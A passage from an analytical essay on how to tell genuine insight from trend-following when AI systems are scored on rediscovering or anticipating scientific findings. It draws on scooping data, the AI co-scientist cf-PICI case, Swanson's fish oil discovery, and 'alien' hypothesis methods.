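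Before anyone makes a finding with μ = 1, a perfectly informed observer would give it a 63% chance of appearing in the period. Once the paper exists, it is easy to call the finding the obvious next step, so people often know only afterwards that the field was about to find a target. The answerability direction might have gone unfound for years if one team had chosen another project, even though it looks like a natural step from the two papers of October 2023.

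### How often scientists get scooped

Historical lists contain only multiples, and mostly famous ones, so we can't use them to estimate how common multiples are among ordinary findings. That estimate requires a record of all the projects in a field, including those that were scooped and never published.

Hill and Stein (2025), in *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science*, found such a record in structural biology, the study of the three-dimensional shapes of proteins and other large molecules. Journals require researchers to upload each structure to the Protein Data Bank before publication, and the bank keeps it secret until the paper comes out, usually two to six months later. If a second team uploads a structure of the same protein during that time, it almost certainly worked without seeing the first team's result. Hill and Stein counted two proteins as the same if their sequences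 were at least 50% similar.

In one of these races, teams at Leiden University and the University of California, Irvine, both worked on the enzyme P450cam bound to its partner protein. Leiden collected its data seven months before Irvine did, but Irvine uploaded its structure on 27 March 2013 and Leiden followed on 3 April. Irvine's paper came out first, in *Science*. The Leiden team noted in its paper that the position and orientation of the partner protein were "essentially identical" in the two structures.

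Such races are uncommon. Hill and Stein found 1,611 of them between 1999 and 2017, involving about 5% of 67,297 projects. The researchers they surveyed guessed that a project had a 27% chance of getting scooped between submission and publication, but the actual figure was about 3%. The count leaves out rivals who were further behind and gave up or changed direction when they saw the winning paper, so the 5% understates how many teams overlap.

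Other methods give similarly low numbers. In Hagstrom's survey, 1.2% of the scientists said that someone had already beaten them on their current project. Clancy reasons that if they were halfway through on average, the risk for a whole project was around 2.5%. Another group found that when a new technical term appeared in evolutionary medicine, more than one paper introduced it in the same year in 5.6% of cases. That is probably too high, because some of those papers had the same author. *Idea twins* (Bikard, 2020) introduced an automatic way to find multiples, which looks for pairs of papers that later authors keep citing together inside the same brackets. It found 10,927 pairs in the PubMed database of biomedical papers, but it can detect only papers with enough citations, so it doesn't give a reliable rate.

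In the Poisson model, a 3% share of multiples corresponds to a μ of only about 0.06. This μ covers the period in which rivals can work without learning of each other's results, so Clancy also considers a longer period. If a researcher drops an idea and the yearly chance that someone else publishes it stays at 2% to 3%, the chance that nobody has published it after 20 years is between 54% and 67%. This assumes a constant yearly chance, but the chance may rise or fall over time.

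More people work on important ideas. Hill and Stein (2025), in *Race to the Bottom*, found that protein structures with more scientific potential attracted more competition, and that teams finished them faster but did lower-quality work. Proteins that several teams solved independently also led to papers with more citations, 26 in five years compared with 17 for the others. Clancy calculates that if an important idea has a 10% chance of being discovered each year, the chance that everyone still misses it after 20 years falls to 12%. He concludes that science has plenty of redundancy in its main ideas but little in the details. The ideas most likely to be missed are those whose importance nobody can see in advance.

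The Cold War provided a rough test, because Soviet and American mathematicians worked in partial isolation for decades. Both sides found Cook's theorem, but only one side found some other results. Persi Diaconis, a mathematician at Harvard, had been stuck on a problem for 20 years and had asked everyone in America who might know how to solve it. Around 1990 he asked a Soviet mathematician and learned that Soviet researchers had done a great deal of work on such problems.

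All this helps the defender. Several teams were probably not about to publish the same thing as a randomly chosen target paper. A system that proposes the paper's main idea has therefore reached an idea that most researchers in the field would not have reached soon.

But a finding can be predictable even if only one team would ever make it. A laboratory that has just solved the mouse version of a protein may well solve the human version next, and rivals may stay away for that reason. A multiple discovery is then unlikely, but anyone who knows the laboratory's habits can guess its next paper. Some versions of Ajith and colleagues' test even supply earlier work by the team whose finding is to be predicted. Data on scooping measure how many people pursue an idea, so they don't show how hard it is to forecast.

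The choice of targets also favours easy findings. Suppose that easy findings have a μ of 3 and hard ones a μ of 0.1. Someone will make 95% of the easy ones in the period but only about 10% of the hard ones. If there are ten hard findings for every easy one, each kind will supply about half of the published papers. A system that can make only the easy findings could score 50% on the test.

### Ideas that have faced a test

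The defender next argues that the alternative, asking experts to rate how novel or exciting a proposal is, is unreliable. A tester might use such ratings to avoid rewarding conventional ideas, but experts can only judge how an idea looks on paper, and they are sometimes badly wrong. Merton cites John Waterston's paper on the velocity of molecules, now a classic, which the Royal Society rejected as "nothing but nonsense". In another case, a committee of the British Association for the Advancement of Science turned down a paper by Lord Rayleigh because his name was missing from the manuscript, then found merit in it after learning who had written it.

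A published finding has usually passed a harder test, because someone ran the experiment or checked the proof. Gottweis, Penades and colleagues (2025) explain in *AI mirrors experimental science to uncover a novel mechanism of gene transfer* that an AI-generated hypothesis can take decades to validate, which makes it hard to judge a system's ideas. They therefore asked a system a question that their own experiments had already answered.

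Suppose a test supplies the question and asks only for the answer. The tester picks ten experiments that could have gone either way, such as whether blocking a certain gene makes a tumour grow faster or slower. A system that knows only which experiments are fashionable will get about half of them right, while one that understands the biology might get 80%. A score of eight out of ten is about 6.9 times as likely from a system that understands the biology (a probability of 0.302) as from one that is guessing (0.044). Starting from even odds, we should be about 87% confident that a system with that score understands something. Because the tester knows how well guessing does, more questions give more evidence.

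In practice, researchers publish successes more often than failures, so a system could do well by always predicting that the idea will work. If 80% of the published answers were positive, this strategy would also score 80%, and the ten questions would no longer distinguish the two systems. A tester would have to include experiments that failed, or choose questions on which success and failure were equally likely to be published.

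Critics can also point out that a research team is unlikely to spend two years on an idea that its members expect to fail. Someone who predicts only what the team will try will therefore propose many sound ideas by relying on the team's judgement about what will work, without having any of their own. Publication also doesn't guarantee that a finding is true. Merton thought that independent discoveries help to confirm a result, but conceded that scientists have sometimes independently arrived at the same error. A system that has read the same literature could easily repeat that error.

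This weakens the argument but doesn't defeat it. A match with a published result gives some evidence about whether an idea works, while a novelty rating gives only the rater's guess. How much evidence a match gives depends on how often such results hold up and how uncertain they were beforehand.

### A mechanism is harder to match than a topic

Money and fashion can make it likely that someone will publish on a topic, but they are much less useful for predicting which explanation will turn out to be right. Clancy's conclusion that science has backups for its main ideas but not for its details suggests the same. A system that predicts somebody will study how a certain gene spreads may only have noticed that the subject is popular. If it also correctly describes how the gene spreads, trend-following becomes a less plausible explanation.

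The best-known case of such a match comes from Imperial College London, where José Penadés, Tiago Costa and their colleagues study how genes move between bacteria. Phages are viruses that infect bacteria. A typical phage has a head, called a capsid, that holds its DNA, and a tail that attaches to a bacterium and delivers the DNA. Phage-inducible chromosomal islands, or PICIs, are stretches of DNA in bacterial chromosomes that use phages to spread. The review *Mobile Genetic Elements as Key Drivers of Bacterial Evolution and Adaptation* explains that such elements depend entirely on a helper phage, which is why biologists have traditionally called them "parasites of parasites".

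Some of these islands, the capsid-forming PICIs or cf-PICIs, make their own heads but have no tails. They matter to medicine because they can carry genes for virulence and antibiotic resistance. They turn up in species as different as *Escherichia coli* and *Klebsiella pneumoniae*, which was puzzling because a phage's tail has to fit the cell's surface, so a phage can usually infect only a narrow range of bacteria.

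The Imperial group found the explanation through laboratory experiments. The heads of cf-PICIs leave the cell without tails and then attach to tails from phages that infect other species. Each tail lets the island enter a different kind of bacterium. He, Patkowski and colleagues reported the experiments in *Cell* in 2025, in a paper on "chimeric infective particles". Imperial College London's *‘Microbial piracy’ uncovers new way to fight drug-resistant infections* notes that the journal also published the account of the AI test.

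Before making the result public, the group asked Google's AI co-scientist how cf-PICIs could spread across bacterial species. The system uses several agents built on language models to propose, criticise and rank hypotheses. Two days later, it returned its suggestions. The top-ranked hypothesis was that cf-PICIs interact with the tails of diverse phages to expand their host range, which is the mechanism the experiments had confirmed.

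A lucky hit is less likely because the system ranked the right answer first. The finding was unpublished, so the system could not have learned it from a paper in its training text. Gottweis and colleagues also assessed the hypotheses ranked second to fifth and found that some opened new lines of research. Penadés said that they all made sense, and that his group was now working on one it had never thought of. A rediscovery test would have counted that hypothesis as a miss.

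News reports exaggerated the contrast with human researchers. A typical headline, from Live Science, was *Google's AI 'co-scientist' cracked 10-year superbug problem in just 2 days*. The group had been thinking about the topic for over ten years, and Penadés told CEU Cardenal Herrera University that the hypothesis took seven years of hard work to validate. The system did none of that validation, so its two days are comparable only to the time the researchers needed to think of the hypothesis, which nobody has reported separately.

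### What the earlier papers already contained

The main criticism is that much of the answer was already in print, much of it in papers by the same group. *Phage-inducible chromosomal islands are ubiquitous within the bacterial universe*, by Fillol-Salom, Martínez-Rubio and colleagues including Penadés (2018), had reported that these islands are widespread and that their DNA travels in infectious particles resembling phages. A year earlier, *Pirating conserved phage mechanisms promotes promiscuous staphylococcal pathogenicity island transfer* had proposed that related islands probably cross between species all the time by exploiting machinery that many phages share. As evidence, it described two islands in different species of *Staphylococcus* that differed at only 3 of 13,847 positions.

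The closest paper was *A widespread family of phage-inducible chromosomal islands only steals bacteriophage tails to spread in nature*, which the group published in 2023. New Scientist reported that the co-scientist had received this paper. The paper already contained the idea that cf-PICIs take tails from phages, but not the idea that the tails could come from phages of other species. At the time, the researchers thought that an island could take tails only from a phage infecting the same cell.

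Penadés accepts much of this. He said that "everything was already published, but in different bits", and that the system had managed to put the bits together. In Boden's terms, that would be a short step that combines familiar ideas.

It is also unclear how much the question helped the system. Google's later paper, *Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist*, says the system received "only minimal background information". Imperial College London's *Google’s AI co-scientist could enhance research, say Imperial researchers* says the system's sources included research papers, web search and "private documents submitted manually". Both statements can be true if the private documents were short background notes. But the people who wrote the question knew the answer, and even a fair summary of a problem can draw attention to the part that matters.

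We can roughly estimate how much the 2023 paper weakens the evidence. Suppose, with invented numbers, that there were five plausible explanations and that an insightful system would rank the right one first 70% of the time. If the literature favoured none of the five, a trend-follower would rank the right one first 20% of the time. A correct first choice would then raise the probability that the system is insightful from 50% to 78%. But if the 2023 paper pointed towards tails strongly enough to raise the trend-follower's chance to 50%, a correct first choice would raise that probability only to 58%.

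So the strength of a matching mechanism as evidence depends on how much of that mechanism was still missing from the literature at the cutoff. This case is also a single success that the group and Google chose to publicise. We can't turn it into a success rate without knowing how many similar questions people have put to the system and how often it failed.

Still, the defender has a good answer to the criticism about earlier papers. The people who wrote the 2023 paper knew its contents better than anyone, so if the last step had been obvious, they should have been the first to take it. They had not drawn the conclusion when they published the paper.

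Critics can reply that the researchers were held back by assuming that the tails had to come from the same cell, and that the co-scientist may have overlooked this assumption. We credit Kekulé with insight because he dropped an assumption in favor of a better idea. If the co-scientist had noticed the assumption and found a reason to doubt it, it would deserve similar credit. But if it overlooked the assumption, it reached the right answer partly through ignorance, as outsiders to a field sometimes do, and the same habit would lead it to propose many ideas that experts have good reasons to reject.

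## The view that AI should be scored on ideas the field would miss

Some researchers accept that anticipating a field's findings takes skill, but they think it is more valuable for AI systems to find sound ideas that the field's researchers are unlikely to reach, which Khosrowi calls expansion. They want testers to give credit for those ideas.

In *Accelerating science with human versus alien artificial intelligences*, Sourati and Evans (2021) point out that the world already has tens of millions of scientists and engineers. They doubt that machines that imitate them are the best investment.

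Two ideas with made-up numbers illustrate the argument. Idea X has a 60% chance of working, and if it works, there is a 90% chance that someone will find it within five years anyway. Idea Y has a 30% chance of working, and if it works, there is a 10% chance that someone will find it in that time. A system that proposes X has a 6% chance (0.6 × 0.1) of giving science something it would otherwise have lacked, while one that proposes Y has a 27% chance (0.3 × 0.9). A rediscovery test that looked five years ahead would rank X higher, because X has a 54% chance of being a hit and Y has a 3% chance.

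### Fish oil and Raynaud's syndrome

The standard example of a sound idea that a field had missed dates from 1986 and involved very little computing. Don Swanson, a mathematician and information scientist, not a physician, was reading about Raynaud's syndrome, in which blood vessels in the fingers and toes narrow too much in the cold. According to *EpiphaNet*, a paper about a later discovery tool, a few reports described unusually thick blood and unusually stiff red blood cells in patients. Swanson then searched for papers on these blood factors that did not mention Raynaud's, and learned that eating fish oil makes blood thinner and red cells more flexible. This suggested that fish oil might help people with Raynaud's.

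Nobody had published that suggestion, because people who knew about fish oil and people who knew about Raynaud's did not read each other's work. Swanson called such cases "undiscovered public knowledge". In *Conceptual biology, hypothesis discovery, and text mining*, Bekhuis (2006) describes the general method, which is to look for papers connecting A with B and separate papers connecting B with C, where no paper connects A with C. Swanson used it again to connect magnesium with migraine. Clinical researchers ran a double-blind trial of fish oil for Raynaud's in 1989, and Sourati and Evans count the fish oil idea among those that experiments later supported.

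However, the method produces far too many candidates. *Extending the mutual information measure to rank inferred literature relationships* describes a program that ranked possible connections by how many intermediate concepts they shared. Fish oil came 1,025th on the list for Raynaud's, and magnesium came 166th for migraine. A more refined statistical measure ranked both even lower. Overlooked connections are easy to generate, but picking the good ones is hard, and Swanson did it by reading and thinking.

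Bekhuis also noticed that builders of such programs mostly tested them by checking whether they could rediscover the fish oil finding. This rediscovery test had only one target, and every builder knew the answer. She suggested also using other established findings, with the literature cut off at a suitable date.

### Predicting the crowd

Sourati and Evans wanted to do on a large scale what Swanson did, so they needed to measure which connections people were likely to make. In *Accelerating science with human-aware artificial intelligence* (*Nature Human Behaviour*, 2023), they treat the first report that a known material has a certain property as a discovery. The material might be a compound found to be ferroelectric, meaning it has an electric polarisation that can be reversed, or a drug found to treat a disease.

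They build a network that links each paper to its authors, the materials named in its title or abstract, and the property if it is named there. They then simulate random walks through the network. Each walk starts at the property, moves to a random paper that mentions it, then to a random author or material in that paper, then to another paper with the same author or material, and so on. A step from one author to another represents a conversation between colleagues, and a step from an author to a material represents the author's experience with it.

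In a network of three papers, Ann and Bea wrote the first, on ferroelectricity, Bea wrote the second, on material X, and Cal wrote the third, on material Y. A random walk from ferroelectricity must go through the first paper, which contains three items (the property, Ann and Bea), so it reaches Bea with probability 1/3. Bea has two papers, so the walk takes the one on X half the time, and from there it lands on X rather than back on Bea half the time. The chance of reaching X through an author is therefore 1/3 × 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/12. The chance for Y is zero, even if Y would make an excellent ferroelectric, because Cal shares no paper with Ann or Bea.

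One version of the method ranks materials by this probability. Another, called deepwalk, uses 250,000 walks of up to 20 steps each through papers from the previous five years. Because authors far outnumber materials, Sourati and Evans adjusted the odds so that a walk was equally likely to go to either. They then deleted the authors from the walks and gave the remaining strings of materials and properties to a program that normally learns the meanings of words from sentences. The program represents each item by a list of numbers, and items that often occur near each other in the walks get similar lists. The predictions are the 50 materials whose lists are most similar to the property's.

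Sourati and Evans used papers from before 2001 to choose energy materials from about 100,000 compounds, then checked the choices against papers published up to the end of 2018. Across three properties, their method's precision, the share of predictions that later appeared in print, was on average about twice that of an earlier method that learned from the text of abstracts and ignored authors.

Only part of this gain comes from knowing about people. Walks without authors also did much better than the text method, perhaps because abstracts contain so many irrelevant words. A fairer comparison uses a neural network that Sourati and Evans trained with and without author information. Adding that information raised precision from 48% to 62% for thermoelectric materials, from 50% to 58% for ferroelectric ones and from 58% to 74% for photovoltaic ones. These are clear improvements, but they fall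 short of doubling precision.

The difference was larger for COVID-19. Using papers from 2015 to 2019, Sourati and Evans predicted which existing drugs researchers would test against the disease. Each version of their method chose 50 drugs. Within 12 months, 36% of the drugs chosen by the version that ranks by probability and 38% of those chosen by the deepwalk version had entered clinical trials, compared with 10% for the text method. By July 2021, 12% of the text method's drugs had entered trials. About 7% of all the candidate drugs had done so by early August 2021, so the text method was not much better than choosing at random.

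A prediction counted as correct if the treatment entered a trial, whatever the trial found. The correct predictions that the text method missed included oxygen, zinc, vitamin D and progesterone. Few papers had connected progesterone directly to coronaviruses, but walks often linked the two through research on immunology and on sex differences in disease. Doctors later started trials of progesterone for similar reasons. Fewer women than men were dying of COVID-19, and progesterone might calm an overactive immune system.

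The COVID-19 test measured whether researchers would try a drug, not whether it would work. The network could also predict who would make discoveries. Of the 50 authors it ranked highest for thermoelectric or ferroelectric materials, 40% published such a discovery in the following year.

### Avoiding the crowd

A system that can predict what researchers will study next can also be directed to look for other ideas. *MirrorMind* (2025) describes doing this for individual scientists. Its system first has to show that it can predict the keywords of a researcher's next papers. It then looks for feasible ideas outside the researcher's predicted path. Such a system needs the skill that rediscovery tests measure, even though it uses that skill to avoid likely findings.

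Sourati and Evans call hypotheses that avoid the crowd "alien". To find them, they give each material two scores. Distance is the length of the shortest path between the material and the property in the network of papers and authors, so a large distance means that few people are in a position to connect the two. Plausibility is how similar the material and the property are according to the text method. After putting both on the same scale, Sourati and Evans combine them:

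score = β × distance + (1 − |β|) × plausibility

The weight β ranges from −1 to 1. At −1, the method picks the candidates closest to the people who study the property, and at 1 it picks those furthest from them, regardless of plausibility. At 0, it uses only plausibility. At 0.2, it slightly favors candidates further from those people, but plausibility counts four times as much as distance.

As β rose, fewer of the predictions appeared in later papers. Those that did appear generally took longer to do so, including for 70% of the diseases other than COVID-19. For COVID-19, nobody during the study period tested any of the drugs chosen with β above 0.4. These results are what should happen if the method avoids ideas that people are about to have, but they would also happen if the ideas were bad.

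Sourati and Evans judged quality without waiting for publication, using calculations that don't depend on whether anyone has studied the material. For thermoelectric materials, which turn temperature differences into voltage, they used estimates of electrical performance based on quantum mechanics, and for ferroelectric materials, calculated polarisation. For diseases, they used a network of interactions between proteins, in which a drug scores well if the proteins it acts on are close to those involved in the disease.

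Sourati and Evans reasoned that if researchers always chose the best projects, quality should fall as soon as the method started to avoid those projects. Instead, the calculated quality held up on average until β reached about 0.4, although agreement with later publications fell sharply around β = 0. In the cases they examined, the average quality of the predictions exceeded that of the discoveries people went on to publish, before dropping at high β. They conclude that the best β is usually between 0.2 and 0.3, where an idea is unlikely to come from the field but still looks promising.

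Their results for individual diseases are more mixed:

| Disease | Predictions later published (β = 0 / 0.2 / 0.4) | Protein score (β = 0 / 0.2 / 0.4) |
|---|---|---|
| Alopecia (hair loss) | 37% / 26% / 25% | 0.152 / 0.165 / 0.200 |
| Glioblastoma (brain cancer) | 33% / 25% / 13% | 0.336 / 0.301 / 0.143 |
| Leukemia | 21% / 16% / 9% | 0.173 / 0.111 / 0.023 |
| Hypertension | 3% / 5% / 9% | 0.553 / 0.490 / 0.361 |

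Alopecia fits the theory well, since the predictions became less likely to be published and their scores improved. Hypertension goes against it on both measures, because the more distant drugs were published more often and scored worse. For most of the diseases, the protein score was lower at 0.2 than at 0, but the loss was usually small, so one could accept it to get ideas that nobody else is likely to have.

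The calculations are also only a rough guide. Estimates of thermoelectric performance existed for about 3,500 of 12,600 materials. A drug that acts on the right proteins may still fail to help, or even make the disease worse. Sourati and Evans showed that some ideas far from where most researchers work look good by standards that experts already use, which is a reason to test them but doesn't show that they work.

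### Coherence and availability

A material paired with a property is a very simple idea. *The Alien Space of Science* (Artiles, Weiss and colleagues, 2026) applies the same approach to research on large language models, where an idea usually combines several techniques.

Artiles and colleagues collected 16,068 papers from AI conferences between 2017 and 2025. A language model summarised the methods in each paper and split the summary into short statements, and a clustering program grouped similar statements from different papers. This produced a vocabulary of 273 "idea atoms". One atom is the use of sparse autoencoders, which separate a model's internal activity into features that people can interpret. Another is the "reversal curse", the tendency of a model that has learned "A is B" to miss that B is A. The average paper contains 3.4 atoms, and the researchers treat any set of three as a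 possible research direction.

Coherence measures how well the atoms fit together. Artiles and colleagues trained a small model on the atoms of real papers to predict each atom from the ones before it. For a set of n atoms, the score is

C = (1/n) × [log p(first atom) + log p(second, given the first) + … ]

If the model gives three atoms probabilities of 0.01, 0.1 and 0.2, their coherence is −2.8. If the probabilities are 0.01, 0.002 and 0.001, the coherence is −5.9, so the atoms make a less likely paper. The model learns these probabilities from what people have published, so coherence measures how closely a set resembles past papers, not whether the idea would work.

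Availability measures whether current researchers in the field are likely to think of the combination. Artiles and colleagues listed all the atoms each author had used, set aside two to four of them, and trained two neural networks to match the missing atoms to the rest of that author's list. To score a new combination, they compare it with 39,791 authors and take the median similarity of the ten closest. They use the median because some people work very broadly (one author had used 145 of the 273 atoms), and an idea that suits only one such person is not available to a community.

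They first considered measuring distance in a network, as Sourati and Evans did, but AI researchers publish on so many subjects that any two atoms are within two steps of each other.

The two scores, each converted to standard units, go into a weighted sum:

F = (1 − β) × coherence + β × unavailability

Here β runs from 0 to 1. Suppose one set of atoms scores 2 for coherence and −1 for unavailability, while another scores 1 and 1.5. At β = 0, the first set scores higher overall, 2 to 1. At β = 0.4, the second scores higher, 1.2 to 0.8.

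Artiles and colleagues tested the availability score on 2,779 authors the model had never seen. For each one, they hid three atoms that the author had used in different papers but never together. Given the author's other work, the model ranked the author's own combination above someone else's 66% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. On held-out real papers, the figure was only 55%. The score picks up something about what a person could come up with, but it is too noisy to rely on for a single author.

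### Familiar and novel combinations in 2025

Artiles and colleagues also ran a rediscovery test. They rebuilt the vocabulary and both models from papers published up to 2024, which gave 191 atoms and 1,143,135 possible sets of three. The targets were the 2,424 different sets of exactly three atoms that appeared in papers from 2025. The method ranked every possible set, and any target in the top 10,000 counted as recovered. Since 10,000 is about 0.9% of all the sets, random choice would recover about the same share of the targets, or 21 of them.

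With coherence alone, the method recovered 762 of the 2,424 targets, 36 times as many as random choice. How much foresight this shows depends on how new the targets were. In 1,411 of them, the three atoms had never appeared together in any earlier paper. Artiles and colleagues call these targets strictly novel, and the method recovered only 29 of them. It recovered 733 of the other 1,013, whose three atoms had already appeared together in an earlier paper, sometimes along with others.

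The method recovered 72% of familiar combinations, which people had already used (733/1,013), and 2% of strictly novel ones, which nobody had used (29/1,411). It did about 83 times better than chance on the familiar combinations and 2.4 times better on the novel ones. The overall figure of 36 times better than chance averages these two very different results.

Giving some weight to unavailability changed the balance:

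| β | All targets recovered | Familiar (of 1,013) | Strictly novel (of 1,411) | Novel share of recovered targets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 762 | 733 (72%) | 29 (2.1%) | 4% |
| 0.4 | 453 | 413 (41%) | 40 (2.8%) | 9% |
| 0.6 | 31 | 15 (1.5%) | 16 (1.1%) | 52% |
| Random choice | 21 | 9 (0.9%) | 12 (0.9%) | 58% |

At β = 0.4, the method recovered 320 fewer familiar combinations but 11 more novel ones, raising the novel total from 29 to 40. This is a large step backwards if all hits count equally, but a small improvement if only ideas the field hadn't combined before count. The 40 novel hits are well above the 12 expected by chance, but the increase could be partly luck, especially as Artiles and colleagues tried eleven values of β. The high share of novel hits at β = 0.6 is not impressive, because random choice would give an even higher share.

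There is better evidence that the availability score works. Artiles and colleagues took the 2025 targets that did not exactly match the atoms of any earlier paper, and looked at the third that were least available to existing authors. Coherence alone recovered 5 of those 708 targets, slightly fewer than chance. With β at 0.4, the method recovered 43, about seven times as many as chance. A reviewer had praised *Judge Decoding*, a paper on making language models generate text faster, as novel. It rose from 1,489th place with coherence alone to first place at β = 0.5.

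To generate new ideas, however, Artiles and colleagues set β to 0.7. At that setting the method recovered only 10 of the 2,424 targets, about half as many as random choice. This may be a good sign, because the setting was meant to avoid what researchers were about to do. But a method that produced nonsense could score just as badly, so we can't use a rediscovery score to judge whether an idea the field would miss is any good.

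### Whether the missed ideas are good

Artiles and colleagues therefore looked for other evidence of quality. They took sets of atoms from their own method at β = 0.7, Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro and random choice, and had Claude turn each set into a research proposal. Ten people with postgraduate degrees in machine learning or computer science each rated one proposal per method on a five-point scale. Proposals based on Artiles and colleagues' sets and on Claude's sets both scored 4.03, compared with 3.75 for random sets and 3.68 for Gemini's.

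Ten ratings per method are too few to establish much, and the random sets did suspiciously well; Claude can probably write a respectable proposal about almost any three techniques. Raters also judged how likely a typical researcher would be to propose each idea, which is close to a direct check on availability, but the published averages don't include those judgments.

One of the alien ideas combines formal grammars, tests of whether a model's explanations are faithful, and training in which a model learns from its own checked answers. It would train models on artificial problems with known solutions, so that researchers could check both answers and explanations. This sounds sensible, and it's easy to imagine a human team proposing it. Artiles and colleagues expect alien ideas to look obvious in hindsight, so this doesn't prove them wrong, but it does make it hard to tell from reading an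 idea whether human researchers would have been unlikely to propose it.

The methods differed more clearly once the experiments were run. An automated system tested ten ideas from each method and wrote reports, which GPT-5.5 compared without being told which method each came from. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average rank was 0.63 for the alien ideas, 0.57 for Claude's, 0.50 for Gemini's and 0.30 for random ones. On a sample of ten pairs of reports, GPT-5.5 agreed with individual experts 68% of the time, and two experts agreed with each other 58% of the time. The alien ideas therefore seem to be better than random combinations and about as good as a leading model's. However, the judge was another language model, and two of the researchers co-founded the company that funded the work and sells research-discovery tools.

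The clearest advantage of Artiles and colleagues' method was the variety of its ideas. When they asked Claude 300 separate times for a novel and feasible combination, 43% of its answers used sparse autoencoders, and the answers amounted to about 57 effectively different ideas by a standard measure of diversity. Their own method scored 225. (Ajith and colleagues also found that model-generated papers were less varied than human ones.) But Claude reached 198 when it produced all 300 combinations in one go and could see what it had already suggested, so much of the repetition came from asking for each combination separately.

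Even a varied set of coherent ideas may be one that researchers have good reasons to avoid. Publications rarely mention failed attempts, so a combination that several laboratories tried and dropped looks just like one that nobody thought of. Suppose overlooked ideas work 30% of the time and dropped ones 5%. Out of 100 unavailable ideas, 25 would work if 80 were overlooked and the rest dropped, but only 10 would work if 20 were overlooked. Nobody knows the real proportion. Researchers may also avoid an idea because it is dangerous, and Artiles and colleagues warn that their method might pick out those ideas in fields whose results could be misused.

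The method also cannot invent a concept. It can only combine atoms found in existing papers, a kind of creativity that Boden calls combination, so it could not have produced Kekulé's ring. In the 2025 test, Artiles and colleagues left out the 26% of statements from new papers that were not close enough to any existing atom. They had also left out 20% of the statements from older papers, so only some of the 26% can have been new concepts, but the method could not have recovered any that were.

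Waiting for the field to confirm the ideas could take many years. Artiles and colleagues had only one year of later papers, and they call their result an early proxy. Sourati and Evans had 18 years, and in that time nobody published most of the ideas that their method chose at high β. Systems like the one in *Reinforcing Agentic Creativity in Scientific Ideation with Night Science* (2026), which also looks for feasible ideas away from existing work, rely on human experts to evaluate and validate their proposals. It would be faster to choose unavailable ideas at random, test them alongside ideas that researchers chose for themselves, and compare how many work.

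## How much of the score following the field can earn

To tell insight from trend-following, we need to know what a pure trend-follower would score on the same test. Testers have rarely measured this directly, but some report how well simple rules and low-effort strategies did. Those scores give a rough lower limit on how much following the field can earn.

### Popularity as a forecast

Krenn, Buffoni and colleagues (2022), in *Predicting the Future of AI with AI*, describe Science4Cast, a 2021 contest to predict which ideas AI researchers would combine next. (Khosrowi's complaint about inferring worth from likelihood was about the 2023 version of this study.) They took 64,719 concepts from the titles and abstracts of 143,000 AI papers, and linked two concepts whenever the same title or abstract mentioned both. Each method then ranked 10 million pairs that no paper had yet linked, from most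 to least likely to be linked within one, three or five years.

The best method reached an AUC of 93%. AUC is the chance that a method ranks a pair of concepts that researchers later linked above a pair that they didn't, so guessing would get 50%. For pairs that at least three later papers linked, AUC rose above 99.5%. The methods used only data on which concepts researchers had already linked and when, not the text of the papers.

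One of the rules had no adjustable parts. It added up the links that the two concepts already had, so a pair with 400 and 300 links would score 700 and rank above a pair with 50 and 20, whether or not there was any reason to combine them. This rule could only follow the field, and it still beat some of the trained models, though it never came first.

Even with an AUC of 93%, most of the pairs a method flags can be wrong, because researchers linked only 1% to 3% of all pairs. Suppose they linked 2%, and the method catches 85% of the linked pairs while wrongly flagging 15% of the others, which is about what an AUC of 93% allows. Out of 10,000 pairs, it would flag 170 of the 200 that researchers went on to link and 1,470 of the 9,800 that they didn't, so only about one flagged pair in ten would be right. A link also means very little, since two terms can appear in the same abstract for many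 reasons. Krenn and colleagues acknowledge that predictable links may not be surprising, and that predicting a link doesn't show whether it is important.

Ajith and colleagues tried something similar with whole topics. They sorted their AI papers into 202 topics and predicted how each topic's share of the literature would change from one year to the next. Extending a straight line through a topic's monthly paper counts into the following year gave predictions with a correlation of 0.52 with the real changes, or 0.57 for pairs of topics. But the predictions accounted for only 15% of the variation for single topics and 19% for pairs, so this method gives some idea of which topics will grow but predicts the size of the change poorly.

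### Scores for whole proposals

A research idea contains much more than a pair of topics, and in the contribution generation task a model writes the title and abstract of a future paper. This is one of seven tasks that Ajith and colleagues built from their set of 98,000 papers. In the other six, a system predicts a paper's co-authors, the earlier work it will build on, its citations in the first year, the older papers that later researchers will combine with it, the growth of topics, and the growth of pairs of topics.

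For contribution generation, they also scored some "proposals" that involved no forecasting. These are the average scores on the 1–10 LACER scale:

| Proposal | Average score |
|---|---|
| A random paper from the same category | 1.27 |
| Qwen3 8B, a small model trained on the previous year's papers | 3.99 |
| OLMo 3 7B, another small model trained the same way | 4.03 |
| A random parent paper (one of the target's influential references), copied | 4.31 |
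| GPT-4o | 4.71 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 5.04 |
| GPT-5 | 5.64 |
| GPT-5 agent with a search tool | 5.86 |
| A paraphrase of the real abstract | 10.00 |

Copying a parent paper, one of the references the tester supplied, requires no thought about the future, yet it beat both small models that had trained on a year of AI research. The best system, the GPT-5 agent, scored 1.55 points more than a copied parent. A perfect answer would have scored 5.69 points more, so the agent covered about 27% of the distance. The agent beat a random paper by 4.59 points, and copying a parent would have earned 3.04 of those points.

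The 27% can't be read as the part of the score that shows insight, because copying a parent doesn't involve guessing what comes next and so isn't a test of following a trend. A system that always proposed the most common kind of follow-up, such as the parent's method on this year's popular dataset, would probably score above 4.31. Only what the agent scored beyond that system could count as insight, and we don't know how much that is.

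The top of the scale is also unrealistic. Two excellent researchers given the same three references would write different papers, so no honest forecaster could average near 10. A more useful ceiling would be the average score for pairs of papers like those on the enzyme P450cam, where two teams did the same work independently. If that average were 8, the agent would have covered 42% of the distance to the ceiling instead of 27%.

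### How far to trust the scale

These percentages assume that a point means the same everywhere on the scale, which is doubtful. The judge's instructions use a parent paper as the example of a score of 1, but randomly chosen parents average 4.31, so the judge is not using the bottom of the scale as Ajith and colleagues defined it. The difference between 4 and 6 could be much larger or smaller than the difference between 8 and 10.

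The comparison with experts doesn't help show how much of the score following the field can earn. The experts were five of the researchers behind the benchmark, and they ranked proposals for ten target papers by similarity to the real abstract. A ranking shows which of two proposals is closer to the target, but not how much closer.

The choice of judge matters too. GPT-5 judged the main results, and it had also written most of the examples that define the scale. Ajith and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.5 judge a sample of 1,000 targets as well:

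| Proposal | Score from GPT-5 | Score from Claude Opus 4.5 | Distance covered (GPT-5 / Claude) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copied parent | 4.30 | 4.05 | 0% / 0% |
| GPT-4o | 4.74 | 4.53 | 8% / 8% |
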